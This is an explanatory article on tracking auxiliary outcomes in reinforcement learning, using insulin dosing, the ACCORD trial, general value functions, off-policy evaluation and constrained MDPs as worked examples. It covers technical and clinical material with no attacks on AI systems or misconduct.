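# Specifying and tracking auxiliary outcomes alongside the reward in reinforcement learning

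## What auxiliary outcomes are and why medicine needs them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error or from records of past decisions, which actions maximize the total of a single number, the reward. It suits problems where each decision affects what the next one should be, so researchers have tried it on medical treatment as well as on games and robots. Actions that raise the reward usually change other things too. For example, a drug regimen that lowers blood sugar may also cause blackouts, weight gain or extra clinic visits. An auxiliary outcome is a defined quantity, other than the reward, that the learned behaviour affects and that the designer wants to track or limit.

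### The basic terms, in an insulin example

People with type 2 diabetes have too much glucose in their blood, and many need insulin to bring it down. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures, coma and death.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 people to build a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. They split each day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime. The *state* summarizes the patient at a given moment, including glucose readings so far, laboratory results, diagnoses and current drugs. The *action* is a dose of insulin. The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state. After each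 action, the patient moves to a new state and the program receives a reward. A very simple reward would be one point if the next reading falls within the study's target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL), and zero otherwise.

Training aims to maximize the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, the sum is *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received a full day (seven periods) from now counts as 0.93, and with γ = 0.9 it counts as 0.48. The choice of γ matters for safety because a low γ gives little weight to an evening dose's effect on the following morning.

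The same dose in the same state can have different results, since a patient may skip lunch or absorb insulin slowly. Training therefore maximises an *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probability. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) defines the value of a policy in a given state as the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward.

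This average can hide how dangerous the out-of-range readings are. Under the one-point reward, a policy that keeps 90% of readings in range averages 0.9 per step whether the other 10% are slightly high or dangerously low. A reading of 2.8 mmol/L needs immediate treatment and a reading of 10.5 does not, yet both score zero.

### Three roles for an auxiliary outcome

Suppose the designer of such a system defines time spent below 3.9 mmol/L as an auxiliary outcome. The least intrusive option is to measure and show it as a *reported outcome*, which has no influence on training. When Wang and colleagues tried their system on 16 patients, they asked the physicians to rate it after each course of treatment. The physicians were rating the finished policy, so their scores (4.50 out of 5 for saving time, 4.29 for safety) did not affect its training.

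A *constrained outcome* comes with a limit that training must respect. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a diabetes simulator that produces a reward *R* and a separate cost *C* at every step. The cost rises when, among other things, the policy intervenes too often, because constant corrections are a burden on patients. Training then looks for the policy π that will

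maximise E_π[Σ γᵗ *R*ₜ] subject to E_π[Σ γᵗ *C*ₜ] ≤ *d*,

where E_π is the expected value under that policy and *d* is the limit. Theorists call this a constrained Markov decision process.

The designer can also give the outcome a weight and add it to the reward, which makes it a *reward term*. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) scores glucose control this way:

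*R* = −3 × (time below 70 mg/dL) − 2 × (time above 250) − 1 × (time between 180 and 250).

Under these weights, an hour below 70 lowers the reward as much as three hours of mildly high glucose, so training will favor a low hour if it prevents more than three mildly high ones. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* adds a term for the treatment itself, subtracting 0.001 times the square of the insulin dose, so doubling a dose quadruples the deduction. A reward made of several weighted terms is called a composite reward.

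A made-up choice between two policies shows how the role given to an auxiliary outcome can change the result of training. Policy A keeps glucose in range 80% of the time and below range 3% of the time. Policy B keeps it in range 85% of the time and below range 6% of the time. If the reward is time in range and low glucose is only reported, training picks B and the report shows the 6%. If the designer limits low glucose to 4%, training picks A. If the limit is 10%, it does not bind, because B already satisfies it, and training picks B again. If the reward instead includes a penalty for low glucose with weight *w*, A scores 80 − 3*w* and B scores 85 − 6*w*, so training picks A once *w* exceeds about 1.7.

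Only reporting an outcome leaves training untouched. A limit on an outcome shapes the policy whenever it binds, and the designer often cannot tell in advance whether it will. A designer who sees the reported 6% can rewrite the reward and train again, but that is a human decision about the specification.

Clinicians already write glucose goals in something close to the constrained form. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) recommends that many adults with a continuous glucose sensor spend more than 70% of their time between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It sets separate limits on low glucose of under 4% of the time below 70 and under 1% below 54. For older adults, the goal for time in range falls to 50%, while the limit on time below 70 falls to 1%.

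### Auxiliary tasks are something else

The word "auxiliary" has an older and better-known use in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) introduced UNREAL, a program that trains on extra tasks alongside the main one, such as controlling how the pixels on a screen change and predicting the next reward from the last three frames. The extra tasks share a neural network with the policy, and with them the program learned to earn the main reward much faster and in many cases reached a better policy. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the tasks shape the features the network extracts from its input, which may indirectly change behaviour.

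Hypoglycaemia matters to the patient whether or not predicting it speeds up learning, whereas a designer would keep the pixel task only as long as it helped the agent learn.

### Why one number is not enough for a treatment

Much early work on reinforcement learning in hospitals used very simple rewards. One well-known system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, received +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Riachi and colleagues point out that a two-valued reward leaves no room for secondary aims such as a shorter stay or a lower cost. Replacing survival with something easier to measure creates a different risk. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a system rewarded only for hitting blood-pressure targets, which might do long-term harm through excessive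 doses of vasopressors. These drugs raise blood pressure quickly, but the reward doesn't count the harm they do later.

AI safety researchers have discussed the general problem since at least 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues described "negative side effects" as one of several ways a badly designed reward leads to unintended behaviour. Riachi and colleagues write that such effects arise when the reward function does not fully capture the designers' objectives or their intended restrictions on behaviour.

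Medicine used the term "side effect" long before reinforcement learning did, and uses it loosely. Due (2023) argues in *What are side effects?* that a side effect is an effect that the drug causes but that was not among the reasons for taking it. Thinner blood is a side effect of aspirin for someone treating a headache, but not for someone who takes aspirin to thin their blood. Side effects can be welcome, such as thicker hair in a man who takes finasteride for an enlarged prostate. Trial staff also record *adverse events*, meaning any harmful occurrence after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. "Auxiliary outcome" is broader than "side effect" and depends less on anyone's intentions. The designer names a quantity and says how to measure it, and the effect on it may turn out to be good, bad or absent.

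Another reason to keep harms separate from benefits is that patients weigh them differently. Someone who drives for a living may accept a higher average glucose in return for fewer lows. The American Diabetes Association tells clinicians to set goals with the patient, tighter where this is safe and looser where the harms of treatment outweigh the benefits. A designer who fixes one set of weights for everyone makes this choice for the patients, possibly without noticing. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) tries to build patients' preferences into the dosing policy. Its method labels past glucose data to reflect the outcomes the patient wants, learns a reward from the labels, and uses a sliding scale to adjust the policy to the preference. The evidence so far comes from simulated patients.

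Clinical trial investigators conventionally name one primary outcome in advance, which determines whether the trial succeeds, then list secondary outcomes and record adverse events separately. Wang and colleagues did the same in their small trial, which had no control group. Mean daily glucose, the primary outcome, fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. Time in range, a secondary outcome measured by a continuous sensor, rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. They counted episodes of severe hypoglycaemia separately and recorded none.

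### The ACCORD trial

The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) best illustrates what separate outcomes can reveal, although doctors rather than a computer chose the doses. The doctors aimed for a target level of glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), much as a policy is trained to maximise a reward. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, so it does not show episodes of hypoglycaemia.

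In *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease to either intensive treatment, aiming for an HbA1c below 6.0%, or standard treatment, aiming for 7.0 to 7.9%. Earlier studies had linked high HbA1c to heart attacks and strokes, so there was good reason to expect that lowering it would help. After a year, the median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

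| Outcome | Intensive | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Median HbA1c at one year | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death (primary outcome) | 352 patients | 371 patients |
| Death from any cause | 257 patients | 203 patients |
| Severe hypoglycaemia needing another person's help | 15.9% | 5.0% |

The difference in the primary outcome could have been due to chance (hazard ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.04). The increase in deaths was harder to attribute to chance (hazard ratio 1.22, interval 1.01 to 1.46) and amounted to roughly one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. More patients in the intensive group also gained over 10 kg. The investigators stopped intensive treatment after a mean of 3.5 years. According to the American Diabetes Association, the two groups no longer differed in total mortality after nine years of follow-up, most of it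 on conventional treatment.

A program rewarded for low HbA1c would have chosen the intensive regimen, and so would one rewarded for avoiding the primary outcome, though only narrowly. That outcome was clinically serious and included cardiovascular death. The harm came to light because the investigators also counted deaths from every cause, and a safety board had the authority to act on the count.

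The trial's data suggest that hypoglycaemia caused few of the excess deaths, although *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* still describes it as their likely cause. In *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*, Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010) found that patients who had suffered a severe episode were more likely to die, in both groups. But among patients who had needed medical help for an episode, the risk of death was lower under intensive treatment than under standard treatment. It was higher under intensive treatment only among those who had never needed such help. They estimated that the higher rate of severe episodes could explain about five of the 57 excess deaths in their analysis, and reviewers judged only one death in the whole trial to be definitely due to hypoglycaemia.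 Patients did not routinely wear continuous glucose sensors, so some fatal episodes may have gone undetected.

On Bonds and colleagues' figures, most of the excess deaths would still have occurred if a specification had limited severe hypoglycaemia to the standard group's rate. Yet severe hypoglycaemia was the harm everybody expected from intensive treatment, so it would have been the obvious outcome to constrain.

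## Theory: predicting each outcome as its own expected value

A designer can use the same mathematics to predict reward and to predict how often a dosing policy will cause low glucose. A policy's value is an expected sum over time, and the number being summed does not have to be a reward. If the number is instead 1 whenever a glucose reading falls below 3.9 mmol/L and 0 otherwise, the same sum gives the expected number of future low readings.

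### The general value function

Researchers call such a prediction a *general value function*. Modayil and Abbas (2023), in *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data*, define it by three parts: a signal *c*, which is the number to add up at each step, a discount γ, and a policy π, which need not be the one now in use. For a patient in state *s*, the prediction is

*v*(*s*) = E_π[*c*₁ + γ*c*₂ + γ²*c*₃ + … | start in *s*].

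*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) includes a simple example of an auxiliary outcome in this form. A simulated taxi must collect and deliver passengers, and a separate prediction gives the probability that it will hit a wall under a given policy.

The original definition, in *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011), has four parts. It replaces the discount with a termination function, which gives the chance that the sum ends on reaching each state, and adds a final amount for when the sum ends. A constant discount γ is the special case in which the sum has the same chance, 1 − γ, of ending at every step. The designer can therefore end the sum at a point unrelated to the main task. *Horde* gives the example of a racer's spouse, who may care less about when the race ends than about when the racer comes home for dinner. A hospital could count low readings until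 30 days after discharge, even if the reward stops at discharge.

A program can learn the prediction from experience by *temporal-difference learning*. After each step from state *s* to state *s*′, it adjusts its current estimate *V*:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + η[*c* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

The bracket compares the old estimate with one based on slightly more information, which is the signal just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The learning rate η, a small number such as 0.1, sets how far the estimate moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the same update for ordinary values, with the reward in place of *c*. With this update, the program learns from every step without waiting for a patient's treatment to finish.

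### An adverse event, with and without a discount

Consider a made-up treatment with three possible results each day. The patient recovers with probability 0.20, suffers an adverse event with probability 0.05, or continues treatment with probability 0.75. Recovery and the adverse event both end the treatment. The signal is 1 on the day of an adverse event and 0 on every other day, so with no discount (γ = 1) the prediction is the probability *p* of ever having the event. A patient who continues faces the same odds again tomorrow, which gives

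*p* = 0.05 + 0.75*p*, so *p* = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20.

Temporal-difference learning gives the same figure. Suppose the current estimate is 0.10 and η is 0.1. An adverse event raises the estimate to 0.19, and a recovery lowers it to 0.09. A day on which the patient continues leaves it unchanged, because the next day's estimate is the same. Each event moves the estimate much further than each recovery, but recoveries are four times as common. On average the two effects cancel when 0.05 × (1 − *V*) = 0.20 × *V*, or *V* = 0.20.

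With a discount of 0.9, the equation becomes *p* = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.75*p*, and the answer falls to 0.05 / 0.325, or about 0.15, even though the treatment is as dangerous as before. The lower figure is the probability that the event happens before an imaginary clock stops, if the clock has a 10% chance of stopping each day. A designer who checked the discounted figure against a limit of 16% would approve a treatment that harms 20% of patients.

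The discount also lowers the prediction for recovery, from 0.80 to about 0.62, so recovery still looks four times as likely as harm. But if the harm appears ten days after the treatment day that caused it, its discounted prediction drops to about 0.05 while that of recovery stays at 0.62. The ratio rises from four to one to more than eleven to one, even though one patient in five still suffers the harm. Many drug harms appear late, so a discount chosen to make training work well can understate them badly.

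Discounting can also mix one outcome with another. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied sepsis treatment with the ±100 survival reward described earlier, a discount of 0.95 per four-hour step and an average stay of 13 steps. They show that a mortality of 21% then gives a value of about 30. By the same formula, a mortality of about 30% with stays of only six steps would also give about 30. A separate undiscounted prediction of death would distinguish these two cases, which the value alone cannot do.

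The remedy is to give the harm its own discount factor, usually γ = 1 with a stated end point. If treatment never ends and events can recur, the undiscounted sum may grow without limit, so the designer needs to sum over a fixed period, such as a year.

### Horde: many predictions at once

Horde was an early system that learned many such predictions at the same time. Sutton and colleagues gave each prediction its own small learner, which they called a demon. The demons shared one stream of sensor data from a mobile robot, but each had its own signal, policy and end point.

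Two of their tests involved predictions they thought useful for safety. In one, a demon predicted how many time steps remained before the robot reached an obstacle. In the other, a demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. The researchers started the robot on carpet, then suspended it in the air, then put it on a wooden floor, and after each change the prediction adjusted to the new stopping time.

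Demons can also learn policies. A *control demon* learns a policy that aims to maximise its own signal. Eight control demons learned to maximise eight different sensor readings from 100,000 steps of random spinning, whereas learning one such policy on its own took about 25,000 steps. For a harmful auxiliary outcome, a control demon that minimised it would estimate the lowest level any policy could reach, which is useful to know before setting a limit.

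*Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) tested the idea on a larger scale. A robot moved at random in a two-metre pen for 7.3 hours while learning 795 predictions, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three discounts and five fixed policies, such as always driving forward. On average, the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation in later sensor readings. The robot then learned predictions for a thousand policies at once. In related work, *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time* (Modayil, White and colleagues, 2012) reported thousands of accurate predictions, made ten times a second, about the policy the robot was actually following.

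When a program learns about one policy while following another, the simple update above can become unstable if the program also generalises between similar states, as any realistic program must. White and colleagues used a modified version, GTD(λ), which scales each update by how much more likely the action was under the policy of interest than under the policy in use. None of the 795 predictions diverged, although some had in earlier runs with larger learning rates.

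The computation needed for extra predictions is therefore a weak reason to track only the reward, since Horde ran on laptops from 2011. But every signal in Horde came from a sensor that the robot already had. Similarly, a hospital can't learn to predict dizziness if it doesn't record it, however many predictors it runs.

### Successor features: combining predictions afterwards

Separate predictions are also easy to combine. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of signals, *r* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … . The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following π is

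*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁ψ₁(*s*, *a*) + *w*₂ψ₂(*s*, *a*) + … ,

where each ψ is the general value function of one signal. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call these quantities *successor features*.

Suppose a policy, from a certain state, will produce 40 discounted in-range readings and 2 discounted low ones. If the penalty for a low reading is 3 points, the policy's value is 40 − 6 = 34. If a clinician thinks the penalty should be 10, the value is 40 − 20 = 20, and calculating it requires no new data or training. The same calculation gave the earlier scores of policies A and B for any penalty *w*.

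The idea comes from the *successor representation*, which stores how often, with discounting, a policy will visit each state. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes such stored predictions as giving up flexibility for speed, since they can be used to answer some questions quickly and others not at all. A full table of state visits is more flexible than successor features, which cover only the signals on the designer's list. With the table, a designer could evaluate a harm that nobody had thought of during training, provided the harm depends only on the states in the table.

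The method requires all the signals to share one discount, which conflicts with the advice to predict late harms without discounting. It also requires the combination to be a weighted sum, a linear assumption that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also makes in its work on policies that exploit a flawed reward. A rule such as "no patient should have more than two severe episodes" doesn't fit a weighted sum because it depends on each patient's total. The designer can make it fit by adding a running count to the state and a new signal for the third episode.

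The last condition is that the policy stays fixed. New weights change a policy's score but do not produce the best policy for those weights. Barreto and colleagues partly address this with *generalised policy improvement*. Given successor features for several policies, the program picks in each state the action with the highest value under any of them. If the predictions are exact, the result is at least as good as every policy in the set. If each prediction can be wrong by up to ε, the result can fall short of the best of them by up to 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ is 0.99. *The Option Keyboard Combining Skills in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method to let the weights change while a program is running, in a resource-management problem and on a simulated four-legged robot.

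### Estimating an outcome under an untried policy

White and colleagues could check a prediction by letting the robot follow the policy it concerned for five seconds. Doctors cannot try out a dosing policy so freely, and they usually have only records of patients whom other doctors treated differently. Estimating a new policy's results from such records is called *off-policy evaluation*.

*Importance sampling* does this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. Call the new policy π_e and the doctors' policy π_b. The weight for patient *n* is a product over all the decisions in that patient's care,

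*w*ₙ = ∏ₜ π_e(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_b(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

If *G*ₙ is the patient's total for some outcome, such as 1 for an adverse event and 0 for none, the two standard estimates from *N* patients are

ordinary importance sampling: (1/*N*) Σ *w*ₙ*G*ₙ

weighted importance sampling: Σ *w*ₙ*G*ₙ / Σ *w*ₙ.

The weights depend only on the treatments, so the same set serves for survival, adverse events and every other outcome.

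An example with four invented patients shows how the estimates behave. Doctors decided twice whether to give each patient a drug. They gave it with probability 0.2 each time, and the new policy would give it with probability 0.8.

| Patient | Drug given | Weight | Adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twice | 4 × 4 = 16 | Yes |
| 2 | First time only | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | No |
| 3 | Second time only | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | No |
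| 4 | Never | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06 | No |

Ordinary importance sampling gives 16 / 4 = 4, an adverse-event rate of 400%. It is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be far outside the possible range. Weighted importance sampling gives 16 / 18.06, or 89%, and always stays between 0 and 100%. As *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the weighted version is biased but consistent, meaning that the bias disappears as the data grow, and researchers often prefer it because it is more stable.

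Both figures depend almost entirely on one patient. The *effective sample size*, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², measures this and is about 1.3 here, so the four patients provide roughly as much information as one. Long courses of treatment worsen the problem because the weights multiply at every decision.

Real records can provide nearly as little usable data. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their sepsis test set, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those 25 were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found an effective sample size of 0.21% among 44,894 Korean stroke patients, equivalent to about 94 patients. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating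 ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses the ratio of effective to actual sample size as a warning that the data may not support a comparison.

Importance sampling also needs some assumptions about the records:

- **Overlap.** The doctors must sometimes have done whatever the new policy would do, in the same kind of patient. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) points out that the weights cannot reveal a complete gap, since a treatment that nobody received leaves no patient to weight.
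- **No hidden confounding.** The recorded state must include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. No statistical test can confirm this.
- **Known treatment probabilities.** Hospitals don't record the probability that a doctor would have chosen each dose, so the analyst has to estimate π_b, and errors in it multiply along with the weights.

Estimates of an auxiliary outcome also depend on who gets measured. If doctors test only patients who look unwell, silent episodes will be missing from the records, and reweighting cannot recover them.

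Gottesman and colleagues show that under one weighted estimator, the best sepsis policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors. This result was badly misleading because only patients who had received neither treatment could count towards the estimate for that policy, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

Other methods avoid the product of weights by learning a value function for the new policy from the stored records. Doubly robust methods combine such a model with importance weights, although Riachi and colleagues note that their performance still depends on the effective sample size. Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation, a method of the first kind. The reward was based mainly on disability three months after the stroke, and the learned policy appeared slightly better than the doctors' (a difference of 0.0069, *p* = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration,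 an auxiliary outcome, raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 (*p* = 0.0002). But when Rhee subtracted from each outcome the part that the patient's condition at admission already predicted, the gain shrank to 0.0025 and could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.29).

The penalty had made a doubtful result look convincing. Rhee presents the subtraction as a stress test, not an estimate of the treatment's true effect, but it is a sensible check for any recorded harm because sicker patients tend to suffer more harms whatever the policy does.

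### What an average hides

Suppose the data are ideal, with 1,000 patients all treated under the policy in question and every adverse event recorded. If ten patients have a given adverse event, its estimated rate is 1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the true rate could be half the estimate or nearly twice it. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%.

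Smaller samples may contain no cases of the event. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no cases is 39% among 94 patients and 78% among 25. Seeing none among 25 patients is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to 11%. The 16-patient insulin trial by Wang and colleagues recorded no severe hypoglycaemia, which by the same calculation is compatible with a true rate of up to 17% among such patients. These calculations give every patient equal weight. With unequal importance weights, a single heavily weighted patient who has the event can multiply the estimate.

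More data would narrow these intervals, but even an exact expected value doesn't show how outcomes are distributed across patients. An average of 0.1 severe episodes per patient per year could mean that one patient in ten has a single episode, or that one in a hundred has ten. The general value function is the same in both cases, so a limit on it can't distinguish them, though most clinicians would want to. The designer can add a second signal for the bad cases, such as a patient's third episode in a year. Another option is distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of possible totals and can be used to estimate how bad the worst 5% are. Estimates of that worst 5% rest on few patients, so they need more data than the average does.

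An overall rate can also hide differences between subgroups. A rate of 1% could consist of 0.5% in nine-tenths of patients and 5.5% in the remaining tenth. A general value function can show this difference because it makes a separate prediction for each state, but only if the state includes whatever distinguishes the vulnerable patients. Estimates for small subgroups are also imprecise. In a sample of 1,000, the vulnerable tenth is 100 people, and five events among them give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%. Rhee found no clear benefit for stroke patients overall, but the estimated effect of treatment differed 4.6-fold between patients with different stroke severity. Rhee treats that difference as a hypothesis for a future trial, which seems right, because dividing a dataset in enough ways will produce some group that stands out by chance.

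## Theory: turning an outcome into a limit on the policy

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) mentioned earlier is the standard way to build a limit on a harm into training, instead of only predicting the harm.

### The constrained Markov decision process

"Markov" means that the probabilities of moving to each possible next state depend only on the current state and action. The diabetes simulator described earlier has one cost and one limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, follow a 1999 monograph by Eitan Altman in allowing several auxiliary costs *C*₁, …, *C*ₘ with limits *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ. If *J*_R(π) is the expected discounted sum of the reward and *J*ᵢ(π) is that of cost *i*, the problem is to

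maximise *J*_R(π) subject to *J*ᵢ(π) ≤ *d*ᵢ for every *i*.

A policy that meets all the limits is *feasible*. Feasibility doesn't depend on the reward, so a large enough gain in reward can't make up for breaking a limit, as it could if the harm were a term in the reward. If no policy is feasible, the designer must loosen a limit or add a safer action.

### A dosing example

Suppose a drug comes in two doses, and the designer limits the risk of a serious side effect to 0.10. The numbers are invented.

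| Dose | Expected benefit | Risk of side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 | 0.05 |
| High | 10 | 0.30 |

Giving everyone the standard dose uses only half the allowed risk, but giving everyone the high dose exceeds the limit. If a fraction *q* of patients receive the high dose, the average risk is 0.05 + 0.25*q* and the average benefit is 6 + 4*q*. The limit requires *q* ≤ 0.2, so the best policy gives the high dose to 20% of patients, chosen at random, for an expected benefit of 6.8.

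The Lagrange multiplier is the penalty per unit of risk at which the limit is just met. Moving one patient to the high dose gains 4 points of benefit and adds 0.25 to that patient's risk, so the penalty is 4 / 0.25 = 16. With this penalty, both doses score the same: 6 − 16 × 0.05 = 10 − 16 × 0.30 = 5.2. The multiplier is also the rate at which expected benefit rises as the limit is loosened. Loosening the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise the expected benefit by 0.16, or 16 points for each additional side effect. A clinician who thinks a side effect is far worse than losing 16 points should ask for a tighter limit.

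### Why the best policy involves chance

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) adds that the same policy is best for any mix of starting states. Neither property is guaranteed once a limit is added.

The reason is easiest to see if the designer searches over visit frequencies instead of policies, as *Linear programming formulation* explains. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted number of times that action *a* is taken in state *s*. With one cost *c* and one limit *d*, the problem becomes

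maximise Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

subject to Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *d*,

Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = *p*(*s*) + γ Σ P(*s* | *z*, *a*) *x*(*z*, *a*) for every state *s*,

and *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0.

The third line requires visits to a state to equal the patients who start there, *p*(*s*), plus the discounted arrivals from every state *z*. The problem is linear in *x*, so standard software can solve it if the states are few enough to list and the probabilities are known. Dividing *x*(*s*, *a*) by its sum over all actions in state *s* then gives the probability of choosing *a* there.

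If a linear program has a best solution, it has one with at most as many non-zero entries as constraints, not counting the requirement that entries be non-negative. With *n* states there are *n* bookkeeping constraints, and every visited state needs at least one non-zero entry, so without a limit one action per state is enough. Each limit adds a constraint and allows one more non-zero entry, so with *K* limits a best policy needs to randomise in at most *K* states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves this for long-run averages, provided every fixed policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves the corresponding result for discounted sums. The dosing example has one state and one limit, and its best policy uses two actions.

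### Objections from the clinic

Assigning doses by chance is hard to defend to a patient. Among 1,000 people in the example, the 200 on the high dose would suffer about 60 of the 100 side effects, although they are no different from the other 800. The policy randomizes only to bring the average rate of side effects up to its limit, whereas trial investigators randomize because they don't know which treatment is better, and their patients consent.

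*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, under a single limit, a round-robin policy, which replaces chance with a rotation, does as well in the long run. But in the example it would give the high dose to every fifth patient, which is just as arbitrary. Repeated treatment raises another problem, because a policy that randomises in a given state may draw a new dose at every visit, indefinitely. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that there is also an optimal policy that stops randomising after a certain step.

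Recording more about each patient helps more. Suppose half the patients are robust and half are frail. The high dose carries a risk of 0.08 for robust patients and 0.52 for frail ones, which still averages 0.30, and everything else stays the same. Giving the high dose to all the robust patients and none of the frail ones yields a benefit of 8 at a risk of 0.065, with no lottery. This leaves some of the risk allowance unused, so the policy with the highest benefit also gives the high dose to about 15% of frail patients, raising the benefit to 8.3. If 80% of the patients were robust, that share would rise to 28%. A frail patient's chance of getting the high dose would therefore depend on how healthy the other patients were, which few clinicians would accept.

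The example also shows that the best policy in a CMDP goes all the way to the limit whenever more harm yields more reward. The American Diabetes Association's goal of less than 4% of time below 70 mg/dL is a ceiling, and doctors are glad to stay well under it. A policy trained with that limit would let time below 70 mg/dL rise to 4% if the extra lows increased time in range.

A policy exactly at its limit has no margin for error. If the true risk of the high dose in the original example is 0.35 instead of 0.30, the 20% policy has an average risk of 0.11 and exceeds the limit. Estimates of rare harms are often off by much more. A designer can train against a tighter limit than the real one, or use a high-confidence ("Seldonian") method, which returns a policy only if the data give strong evidence that it meets the limit.

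### The Lagrangian method

Realistic problems have too many states for a linear program. The most common alternative puts a price λ on the cost and adjusts the price during training. It looks for a policy and a price that solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of *J*_R(π) − λ(*J*_C(π) − *d*).

Training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold λ fixed and train the policy on the single number *r* − λ*c*, with any ordinary reinforcement learning method.
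2. Estimate the policy's expected cost and change the price to λ + α(*J*_C − *d*), or to zero if that is negative. The step size α sets how fast the price moves.

This works because of *strong duality*: the best value obtainable by penalizing the outcome equals the best value obtainable under the limit. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) showed that the two values are equal for a broad class of problems, including discounted ones. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) extended the result to a class of long-run average problems for which no linear program is available.

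In the dosing example with α = 25, training would go as follows.

| Round | Price λ | Better dose at that price | Risk | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | High | 0.30 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | High | 0.30 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | High | 0.30 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | High | 0.30 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | Standard | 0.05 | 18.75 |
| 6 | 18.75 | Standard | 0.05 | 17.5 |
| 7 | 17.5 | Standard | 0.05 | 16.25 |
| 8 | 16.25 | Standard | 0.05 | 15 |
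| 9 | 15 | High | 0.30 | 20 |

From round 4 the process repeats every five rounds, with one round of the high dose and four of the standard dose. The average over a cycle exactly matches the 20% policy, but no single round uses that policy. The high dose is better for everyone when the multiplier is below 16, and the standard dose is better for everyone when it is above 16. A smaller α keeps the multiplier closer to 16, but the policy still switches. Neural-network policies change more gradually, but the multiplier still changes only after the outcome has changed, so both the multiplier and the outcome tend to overshoot.

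Theoretical guarantees for the method therefore often apply to a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The algorithm in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) returns one of these policies at random. A hospital that draws a new policy for each patient reproduces the 20% policy, but if it draws once and uses the result for everyone, there is about a one-in-five chance that all patients get the high dose.

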